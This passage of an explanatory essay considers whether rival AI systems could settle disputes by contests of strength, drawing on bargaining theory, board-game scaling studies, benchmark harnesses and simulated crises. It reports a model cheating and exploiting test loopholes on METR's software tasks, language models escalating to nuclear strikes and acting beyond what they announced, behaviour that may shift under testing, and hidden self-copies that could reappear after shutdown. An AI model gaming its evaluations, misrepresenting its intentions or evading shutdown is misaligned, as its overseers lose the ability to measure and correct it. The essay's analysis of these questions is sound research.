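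According to the theorem, such devices can support any outcome that meets two conditions. First, some combination of actions, or a lottery over combinations, must be able to produce it. Second, each player, knowing its own private information but not the other's, must expect at least as much from the outcome as from breaking away and facing the harshest response. No other outcomes are possible in equilibrium. Earlier results also required that no player could gain by pretending to be stronger or weaker than it was. Fey and Ramsay's finding that no procedure can guarantee peace when a war would cost too little depends on that requirement. It is unnecessary here because the players cannot falsify what they reveal.

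#### A lottery at the true odds

One example is a dispute over territory, adapted from Slantchev and Tarar. Country 1 offers country 2 a share, and if country 2 refuses, they go to war. Country 1 doesn't know whether country 2's army is strong or weak. Country 2 also has a weak point in one of two places, and country 1 doesn't know which. Country 1 could make a sneak attack on one of them, but it would lose more by picking the wrong place than it would gain by picking the right one, so it doesn't attack while it has to guess. Inspectors sent to assess the army would also see where the weak point is.

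Suppose the territory is worth 100, each side would lose 20 by fighting, whoever wins, and country 2 would win 70 per cent of the time if strong and 30 per cent if weak. Country 1 thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that country 2 is strong. Country 2 would accept an offer of 50 either way, but would accept an offer of 10 only if it is weak. The low offer is worth 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 10 = 74 to country 1 on average, compared with 50 for the high offer, so country 1 makes the low offer and has to fight whenever country 2 is strong. A strong country 2 gains nothing by inviting inspectors, because country 1 would then offer it 50, the same as it expects from a war, and would also know where to attack.

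Conditional disclosure lets country 2 reveal its strength safely. Country 2 allows inspection only if country 1 is already bound not to exploit any weak point it finds and to settle who gets the territory by a lottery, in which each country's chance of winning equals its chance of winning a war.

| | Country 2 is strong | Country 2 is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Country 1's average from a war | 10 | 50 |
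| Country 2's average from a war | 50 | 10 |
| Country 1's average from the lottery | 30 | 70 |
| Country 2's average from the lottery | 70 | 30 |

The lottery gives each side 20 more than a war would, whichever kind of army country 2 has. But country 1 expects only 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 30 = 62 from the lottery, less than the 74 it expects from the low offer. It agrees to the lottery only if country 2 can commit to fighting when country 1 refuses, because country 1 expects 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 10 = 42 from a war with an opponent of unknown strength.

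The lottery makes a trial of strength unnecessary if both countries agree that the facts imply odds of 70 to 30, as the model assumes. Two real AI systems could see all the same facts and still disagree about the odds, and they would then need a trial to settle the disagreement.

#### Programs that simulate each other

A device that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself is fragile, because it would punish a rival that had the same intentions but slightly different code. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore also design a program that simulates the other program and cooperates if that program does. Two such programs could go on simulating each other for ever. To prevent this, their program has a small probability ε, at each level of simulation, of cooperating without first checking. A cheat can sometimes exploit this. On average it gains at most

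u((1 − ε)⁻² − 1)

where u is the highest payoff in the game. The simulations end once two levels in a row draw the exception, which takes 1/ε + 1/ε² levels on average.

| ε | Most a cheat can gain if u is 100 | Average number of levels |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 23.5 | 110 |
| 5% | 10.8 | 420 |
| 1% | 2.0 | 10,100 |

Making the program harder to cheat takes much more computing, and the number of simulated programs can grow exponentially with the number of levels of simulation. Programmers with limited computing power may take shortcuts. In a prisoner's dilemma tournament discussed in AXRP's *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), a podcast interview, many entrants looked for text in the opponent's code that promised cooperation. A program could include that text and then betray its opponent.

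The rivals also have to show that the code they share controls what they do, and sharing it may reveal the information they want to protect. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest putting copies of both systems in a secure box, where they can read each other's full code but can report only the commitment devices' outputs. If a copy tries to send out anything that the other side's device withheld, the box deletes its contents. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that no current AI system or human institution is transparent enough for this scheme or able to make the commitments it requires. Neural networks trained separately by different developers may also be unable to read each other's commitments unless the developers cooperate.

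### Forgetting what the trial revealed

*Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) studies a similar box in terms of memory. It describes a hypothetical pill that lets a person erase chosen memories in a way that others can observe. Two countries each send a general to the other's military base to look at all its weapons. The generals negotiate a settlement based on how the war would have gone, then forget what they saw, so that neither can use the other's tactics in an attack. The paper cites the Battle of the Champions as a historical variant in which two Greek states avoided a full-scale conflict, though in Herodotus's account a full battle followed.

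People cannot take such a pill, but software can come close. A fresh instance of a language model can receive the secret information, take part in the negotiation and then be deleted. To prove that no information survives, the rivals would run it in a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of a chip that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read. The chip can produce an attestation, a cryptographic proof of which program is running. Schlegel and Sun cite a test in which this protection slowed AI computing by less than 7 per cent on one kind of Nvidia chip.

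Both sides then have to trust the chip's manufacturer and the program. Schlegel and Sun acknowledge that researchers have extracted secrets from such chips, for example by timing the chips' use of memory. An attacker would have a much stronger motive to extract a military rival's secrets than a business's.

Forgetting also works only with a binding agreement. If the rivals forget before they reach a deal, they go back to their old beliefs and may fight after all. The terms of the deal also reveal some of what was meant to stay hidden. If the generals agree on a division of 70 to 30, each government learns roughly how strong the other is, even if nobody remembers the weapons.

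#### Whether language models trust the box

An AI system has to judge whether its environment is secure before it reveals anything. Bottazzi and Park (2026) tested this with ten language models in *Security awareness in LLM agents*. Each model played an inventor's agent answering questions from a possible buyer, and the researchers varied what it learned about its environment. Across 2,000 runs, another model scored how much of the invention the agent revealed, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything).

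| What the agent learned | Average score |
|---|---|
| Its instructions say the environment is not secure | 0.30 |
| Its instructions say the environment is secure | 0.45 |
| The same, and a check confirms it | 0.47 |
| The same, but the check fails | 0.09 |

The agents revealed about 50% more when a sentence in their instructions called the environment secure, without any evidence. A successful security check added little on average, because seven of the ten models then revealed more and three revealed less. A failed check made all ten more guarded. The environment was never secure and the researchers made up the check results, so the experiment tests how models respond to evidence, not whether the hardware works.

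In a trial of strength, a system that believes an unsupported claim may reveal its strength to a rival that is recording everything, and one that distrusts a valid proof will turn down a useful trial. Bottazzi and Park had earlier let language models negotiate alliances in the board game Diplomacy, where a player's secret is its plans. They expected more alliances when players were promised that talks would be deleted if no deal resulted, but the players formed fewer and weaker ones.

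### Making the result binding

Language models already run into the problem of promises that nobody enforces. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), four models played 320 games that could end in war. War broke out in 65 per cent of the basic games and 42.5 per cent of those in which the players could talk. When the players knew that the game would last exactly ten rounds, every game ended in war. Theory would lead us to expect this, since nobody can punish a player for breaking a promise in the last round. No version of the game had binding agreements, so the experiment doesn't show how much they would help.

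Clifton suggests that two AI systems, A and B, could bind themselves by building a successor whose goal is to follow their treaty. According to a participant in the 2017 discussion, the two would agree on a design, build the successor where both can watch, gradually hand over their resources and then shut down. Suppose each controls 50 units and hands over one per round. After 20 rounds, the successor has 40 units and A and B have 30 each. If B stops then, it has at most one unit more than A, and it also faces the successor. Stopping earlier gains B just as little, because few units have been handed over.

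The main weakness of champion combat is that the losing side still has its army. A successor AI could remove this weakness if both rivals gave it their forces before the trial, since the loser would then have nothing left to fight with. But each rival would have to trust that the other had no hidden forces and no copy of itself elsewhere that could reappear after it was shut down. The successor would also have to be told how much weight to give each side's goals. That depends on who would have won, so the rivals would still need a trial, though the successor could enforce its result.

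*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, October 2026) describes a less drastic proposal, a program called the Airlock that stands between an AI agent and everything a contract protects. The Airlock carries out an action only if the agent first supplies a correct mathematical proof that the action keeps to the contract. In the paper's example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to book a trip for at most 2,000 euros, using only hotels rated 7 or higher. The agent tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission, but the booking fails because the agent cannot prove that the hotel has the required rating. The Airlock also holds the agency's 300-euro fee and pays it when the agent proves that the work is complete.

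Two rivals could use the same arrangement for a trial of strength by lodging the prize, or a large enough deposit, with the Airlock, which would pay whichever side proved it had won. For matters that no formula can decide, the contract can name a particular AI model, with fixed instructions, and treat its verdict as true. At Thyrea, such a model could have ruled on whether the two surviving Argives or the one Spartan who stayed on the field had won.

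Both sides would have to trust the Airlock's software, its proof checker and its description of how actions affect the world, though not each other's agents. Ciliberto and colleagues prove their guarantees for one agent working under one contract, and their examples are commercial. They also warn that enforcement cannot fix a contract with the wrong terms. The Airlock controls only what it holds, so a loser with an army outside it could still attack. Money or access to computers would be easier to place in the Airlock than a province.

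### Commitments that clash

Better ways of making promises can also cause wars. Clifton's example is two agents that each commit to a demand before they know what the other has committed to. In the dispute over territory, a strong country 2 would accept 50 or more, and country 1 would accept any division that left it at least 10, so they could settle on any division that gives country 2 between 50 and 90. Country 1 might bind itself never to concede more than 55, hoping that country 2 will give way, while country 2 binds itself to take no less than 70. Each demand is reasonable on its own, but no division satisfies both, so the countries go to war. Proof of strength doesn't prevent this, because the two countries may already agree exactly on who would win.

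Clifton suggests that agents could add a fallback bargaining process to try before fighting if their first commitments clash. A trial of strength could be that fallback, but only if both sides had agreed beforehand how its result would determine their shares. He also warns that a partial improvement could make matters worse, since an agent whose threats became more credible might make and carry out more of them.

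Some agents might also mind war less than the argument for a trial assumes. Clifton considers spite, in which an agent values harming its rival, and suggests that rewarding agents in training for doing better than their opponents could produce it. Suppose A and B each value the other's losses in the fighting as much as a gain of 15. Each then loses only 5 on balance from a war, which lowers the limit on the sum of their estimates from 1.4 to 1.1, so a trial would have to bring them much closer to agreement.

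### Rivals whose strength is changing

Goldstein expects AI capabilities to grow quickly and sometimes in sudden jumps, which would make any bargain based on today's strength hard to keep. Suppose two systems are equal today, but one doubles in strength every six months and the other every eight. After two years the first has grown 16-fold and the second 8-fold, so the first is twice as strong and has reason to reopen an equal division. Goldstein proposes capping improvements in capabilities. Repeated trials could track the shift, but the weaker side would have to give up more each time and might prefer to fight while the two were still equal.

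A rival may also worry less about how strong the other side is than about how it would use its strength. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) adapts signalling models by Fearon and Powell to a state that is about to gain a decisive advantage from powerful AI. Its rival must decide whether to attack before that happens. To avoid the attack, the leading state needs to show that it would not use the advantage to violate its rival's sovereignty. Winning a trial of strength would not show this, and could convince the rival that it had little time left to attack.

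## What tests of current AI systems show about measuring relative strength

No one seems to have published an experiment in which two AI systems settled a dispute by a test contest. The nearest evidence comes from work with other aims. Board-game programs show how well a small contest can forecast a larger one. Tests of commercial models show how much a ranking depends on how testers run the test, and simulated crises show what language models do when they are losing.

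### Small boards and large boards

In Hex, two players take turns placing tokens on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their own two sides wins. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, chose Hex because a larger board makes the game harder without changing the rules. He trained about 200 programs on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, using AlphaZero, a method in which a program learns by playing against itself. The programs differed in size and training time, and so in how much computing they used. Jones saved copies of the programs at different stages of training and ran about 700 million matches between them.

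He then fitted a curve linking computing to playing strength on the small boards only. It accurately forecast the results on the larger boards, and the error shrank exponentially as he added more small boards. Forecasting from small boards could save a lot of computing, because the amount needed for perfect play grew about sevenfold with each step in board size. Perfect play on a 6×6 board took about 1/343 of the computing it took on a 9×9 board.

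Jones measured strength with Elo ratings, a system from chess that turns the gap between two players' ratings into a chance of winning. On every size of board, ten times as much computing added about 500 points, until a program played perfectly. A player with a lead of d points wins with probability

1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

so a player with k times its opponent's computing wins with probability k^1.25/(k^1.25 + 1). Jones compares this with a toy game in which each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of computing, and the highest number wins. The chance of winning the toy game is k/(k + 1), the formula that Leeson used for trial by battle.

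| Advantage in computing | Lead in Elo points | Chance of winning at Hex | Chance of winning the toy game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 150 | 70% | 67% |
| 4 times | 300 | 85% | 80% |
| 10 times | 500 | 95% | 91% |

These odds are the same on a small board as on a large one, as long as neither player plays perfectly. Suppose perfect play takes 1 unit of computing on a 5×5 board, 49 units on a 7×7 board and 343 on an 8×8 board, and two rivals have 100 and 200 units. The rivals would be evenly matched on every board up to 7×7, and the stronger one's advantage would first appear at 8×8. A trial of strength therefore has to be hard enough for at least one side to make mistakes if it is to show which side is stronger.

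Jones trained separate programs for each board, all by the same method. He could therefore forecast how strong a program with a given amount of computing would be, but not necessarily which of two particular rivals would win. Rival AI systems may differ in design and training data as well as in computing, and one might do relatively better on small problems than on large ones.

Ratings can also fail to show who would beat whom. They are based on the assumption that if A usually beats B, and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C, which is false in games like rock-paper-scissors. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70 per cent of the time, all three get the same rating although every match has a clear favourite. Two rivals who want to know which of them would win should therefore play each other instead of comparing their scores against a third party.

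The rivals would also have to agree on how long each side may think. Jones found that a program with a tenth of its opponent's training could make up the difference by using about 15 times as much computing during the match. A rival that expected to have little time to think in a real fight could therefore look much stronger in a trial that allowed more time.

Jones wondered whether the smooth relationship held only for Hex, with its simple rules. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, trained AlphaZero programs on two other board games, Connect Four and Pentago, repeating each training run six times. According to *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024), they found that strength grew with computing in a similar way, and also grew with the size of the program. In all three games, both players see the whole board and play by the same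 rules. None of the studies shows whether small contests predict large ones when rivals can hide their forces or change the rules.

### One model with two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of abstract, turn-based games that come without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal. In September 2026 ARC Prize, which runs ARC-AGI-3, tested OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses, the software that passes information to a model and carries out its moves. With the Standard harness, Astra carried forward only the notes it chose to keep. The Provider Adapter harness used features designed by OpenAI to also preserve Astra's reasoning between requests and condense long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores.

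| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra's score depended more on the harness than on reasoning effort. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra with no reasoning effort in OpenAI's harness beat Astra at maximum effort in the standard one by 34 points. A rival that scored 80 per cent in both harnesses would have beaten Astra in the standard harness and lost to it in OpenAI's.

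ARC Prize now reports both Standard and Provider Adapter scores because it thinks they answer different questions. The Standard harness compares models under the same conditions, while the Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with the tools its developer built for it. A trial of strength should likewise let each side use its own tools, since each would use them in a war. But then the trial also tests the tools, which a loser may be able to improve quickly. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes such an improvement for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The two settings let the harness keep the model's reasoning and condense long conversations. A side that lost a trial and then tripled its score by changing two settings would have good reason to reject the result.

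Comparing scores from different harnesses can also exaggerate a lead. TNW reports that many accounts, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, although only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. With that harness, Astra's best score was 62.7 per cent, or 8 times Sol's instead of 13 times. Astra was well ahead either way, but rivals dividing a prize according to relative strength would need to know the size of the gap as well as who was ahead.

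The Provider Adapter scores are also too high to distinguish between strong rivals. Two systems that both score 99 per cent may differ greatly on harder problems, just as Hex players who are evenly matched on a small board may not be on a large one. ARC Prize warns that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, and don't represent the complexity of the real world.

### Whether cheating counts as winning

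METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. Length here means how long the task takes a skilled person. METR (2026) reported in June that GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated on its software tasks more often than any public model it had tested with the same harness. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes cheating as breaking the rules or taking advantage of loopholes. Sol's time horizon depended on how METR treated the attempts in which it cheated.

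| Treatment of attempts that involved cheating | Sol's time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours |

Leaving the attempts out removed the data for several of the longest tasks. According to R&D World, the uncertainty range around the 71-hour figure was then 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

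The rule for scoring cheating can decide which system wins. By METR's usual rule, Transformer reports, Sol was roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind its Claude Mythos. Counting the cheating as success raises Sol's figure about 24-fold, which could put it ahead of both. Suppose that system A completes 40 of 100 tasks honestly, cheats on 20 and fails 40, while system B completes 50 honestly and fails the rest. If cheating counts as failure, B wins by 50 to 40. If the testers leave out the tasks on which A cheated, A completes 40 of 80, or 50 per cent, and ties with B. If cheating counts as success, A wins by 60 to 50.

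It isn't obvious whether a trial of strength predicts a fight better if it counts results that exploit flaws in the test software. No referee would disallow such exploits in a war, and a system that finds a flaw may be showing the skill that would help it break into a rival's computers. But it may instead have found a shortcut that exists only in the test, such as a file containing the answers. The rivals could agree on a rule beforehand, but they could not list every loophole a clever system might find.

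A tester may also depend on one of the contestants. OpenAI gave METR access to Sol and its reasoning. Because some of this information was sensitive, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report. Two hostile rivals would need a tester whose report neither could block.

### Six successes against three

Some tests seem to show a clear winner after very few attempts. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that Claude Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

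Mythos succeeded twice as often, but equally strong models could easily have produced this result. Fisher's exact test shows how easily. The two models made 20 attempts, and 9 succeeded. If the models were equally strong, those 9 successes could fall on any 9 of the 20 attempts with equal probability, which gives 167,960 possible arrangements. In 62,120 of them, one model or the other gets at least 6 of the 9 successes. The chance of a gap at least this large between equal models is therefore

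62,120/167,960 = 0.37

or more than one in three. Scientists commonly ask for a figure below 0.05 before they call a difference significant.

The result is still some evidence that Mythos is stronger. Two models with true success rates of 60 and 30 per cent would produce these exact scores about 2.5 times as often as two models that each succeeded 45 per cent of the time. A rival that initially thought these two possibilities equally likely would now see about a 72 per cent chance that the gap was real. That might change the terms it would accept, but would rarely persuade it to give up a valuable prize. If the true rates are 60 and 30 per cent, testers need about 42 attempts by each model for a four in five chance of finding a statistically significant difference.

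A trial also gives more information if testers record how far each attempt went. The Decoder describes an AISI chart in which both models completed about 22 of the 32 steps on average when they could use 100 million tokens, the units of text that a model processes, so they look almost equal on this measure. Models did better when they used more tokens, so the number of tokens testers allow affects the result, as thinking time does in Hex.

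The simulated network had no active defenders or security monitoring, so the test measures how well a model attacks a poorly protected target. In a war between AI systems, each side would also defend itself. The results also go out of date quickly. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the institute estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and both of these models then beat that trend. At that rate, the length grows almost sixfold in a year.

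### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Even an accurate measurement prevents a fight only if the weaker side responds to it. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of two nuclear powers in a crisis, one with more nuclear weapons and the other with a larger army. The models played 21 games, including one for each model against a copy of itself.

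Each turn had several steps:

1. Each model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move.
2. It announced what it intended to do, then chose what it would actually do, which could be different.
3. The program revealed both choices at once and moved the balance of territory towards the side that had escalated more.

The models chose from 30 actions ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. A side won outright if the balance moved far enough in its favour, and otherwise the side that was ahead at the end won. Nine games had no deadline except a 40-turn limit, and twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns. The program sometimes replaced a nuclear action with a more extreme one as a simulated accident, and only the side that had taken the action learned of it.

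Each turn, the program gave the models their shares of total conventional and nuclear power. In one example, a country had 39 per cent of the conventional power but 57 per cent of the nuclear power. Receiving this information resembles holding an informative trial of strength every turn with no loss to either side. Yet no model chose any of the eight actions that conceded something. The mildest action any of them took, returning its forces to their pre-crisis positions, made up 6.9 per cent of all choices.

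Opponents usually did not back down after the other side escalated. They de-escalated after 25 per cent of the 268 nuclear-level actions that Payne could follow up, and after 27 per cent of 285 explicit threats. Payne gives two figures for how often they de-escalated after the use of tactical nuclear weapons, 18 and 14 per cent. At least one side used such weapons in 95 per cent of the games.

The power shares were also a poor guide to who would win. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games without a deadline against the other models, despite holding 57 per cent of the nuclear power. Its opponents learned that it would not use this advantage and kept pushing. It won six of its eight games with deadlines because it escalated sharply when it was about to lose. In these games, strength is separate from willingness to use it, just as resource-holding potential is separate from the value of the prize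 in animal contests.

The models' conduct when little was at stake was an equally poor guide to what they would do later. Claude's actions matched its announcements 84 per cent of the time at low levels of escalation, but went further than announced 70 per cent of the time at middle levels and 60 per cent at high levels. In one game, GPT-5.2 had a record of doing less than it threatened, and Gemini predicted a conventional attack on turn 19. GPT-5.2 instead chose a campaign of nuclear strikes, which the accident rule turned into all-out nuclear war. A rival that judged a system's resolve from a small contest could also underestimate how far it would go.

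Payne suggests that training may have left the models able to escalate but not to capitulate, or that they treat every concession as ruinous to their reputation. But the games gave them strong reasons not to concede. The less aggressive side lost territory, and several scenarios described defeat as catastrophic. In one, losing meant the end of the government and prison or execution for its leaders. Like an animal with no future worth saving, a leader in this scenario has little reason to retreat. The rivals also had different advantages, so neither was clearly weaker overall.

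The games don't show that language models would refuse a reasonable settlement after losing a trial, because the two sides had no way to sign one, such as a division of the prize or a lottery for it. Payne also warns that 21 games are too few to establish all his findings, and that newer models may behave differently.

### Teaching a model to follow a bargaining policy

A developer could try to train a model to accept the result of a trial of strength that it loses. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tested a related policy in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*. Suppose that a business rival threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking your company unless your AI agent gives up a market. You could instruct the agent to take a threat to burn the $100 just as seriously. The harmless threat would then be as likely to work as the harmful one, and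 if the agent refused, only the rival would be harmed. The harmless threat stands in for the harmful one, much as a trial of strength stands in for a fight.

The difficulty is to make a model respond to the two threats in the same way. Left to itself, it might ignore a threat to burn money. Oesterheld and colleagues wrote 101 scenarios, each with a harmful version of a threat, a harmless substitute that would cost the threatener equally much and a pointless threat that the model was supposed to ignore. They sampled each model's decision 20 times per scenario and compared how often it gave in. They tried four methods:

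- A prompt that explained the policy and told the model to follow it.
- A three-step procedure. The model first decided whether the threat was a substitute, then translated it into the harmful version, and finally responded to the translation in a new conversation that did not mention the policy.
- The same procedure with a model that they had trained to translate.
- Training the model directly on examples of the responses they wanted.

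Direct training and the three-step procedure worked about equally well, and much better than the prompt. The three-step procedure also changed the models' other behaviour least. When money was about to burn for reasons unrelated to threats, models using it responded differently from normal by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points, compared with about 9 for the trained models. But GPT-3.5 often refused to translate threats, and produced usable answers in only 55 of the 101 scenarios. The researchers used older models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and trained only GPT-3.5.

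The results suggest that developers can make a model treat a symbolic loss as it would a real one, but that explaining the policy is not enough. A similar procedure might translate "you lost the trial" into "you lost the fight" before the model decides what to do. However, accepting a lost trial is harder than responding to a threat. Each model made one decision about an imaginary case, whereas the loser of a trial would have to keep its word for as long as it could gain by breaking it.

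Oesterheld and colleagues add that the policy works only if the other side believes in it. A developer could offer evidence by testing how often its model keeps its word after losing a trial. In the earlier example, the side with a secret weapon needed its rival to keep its word more than about 64 per cent of the time. If the rival's model did so in 18 of 20 tests, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 68 to 99 per cent, so even its lower end would be just above the required level. But models can behave differently when they know they are being tested, and GPT-5.2's conduct in Payne's games changed completely when it faced a deadline. Twenty tests with nothing at stake are therefore weak evidence of what a model would do after losing something valuable.
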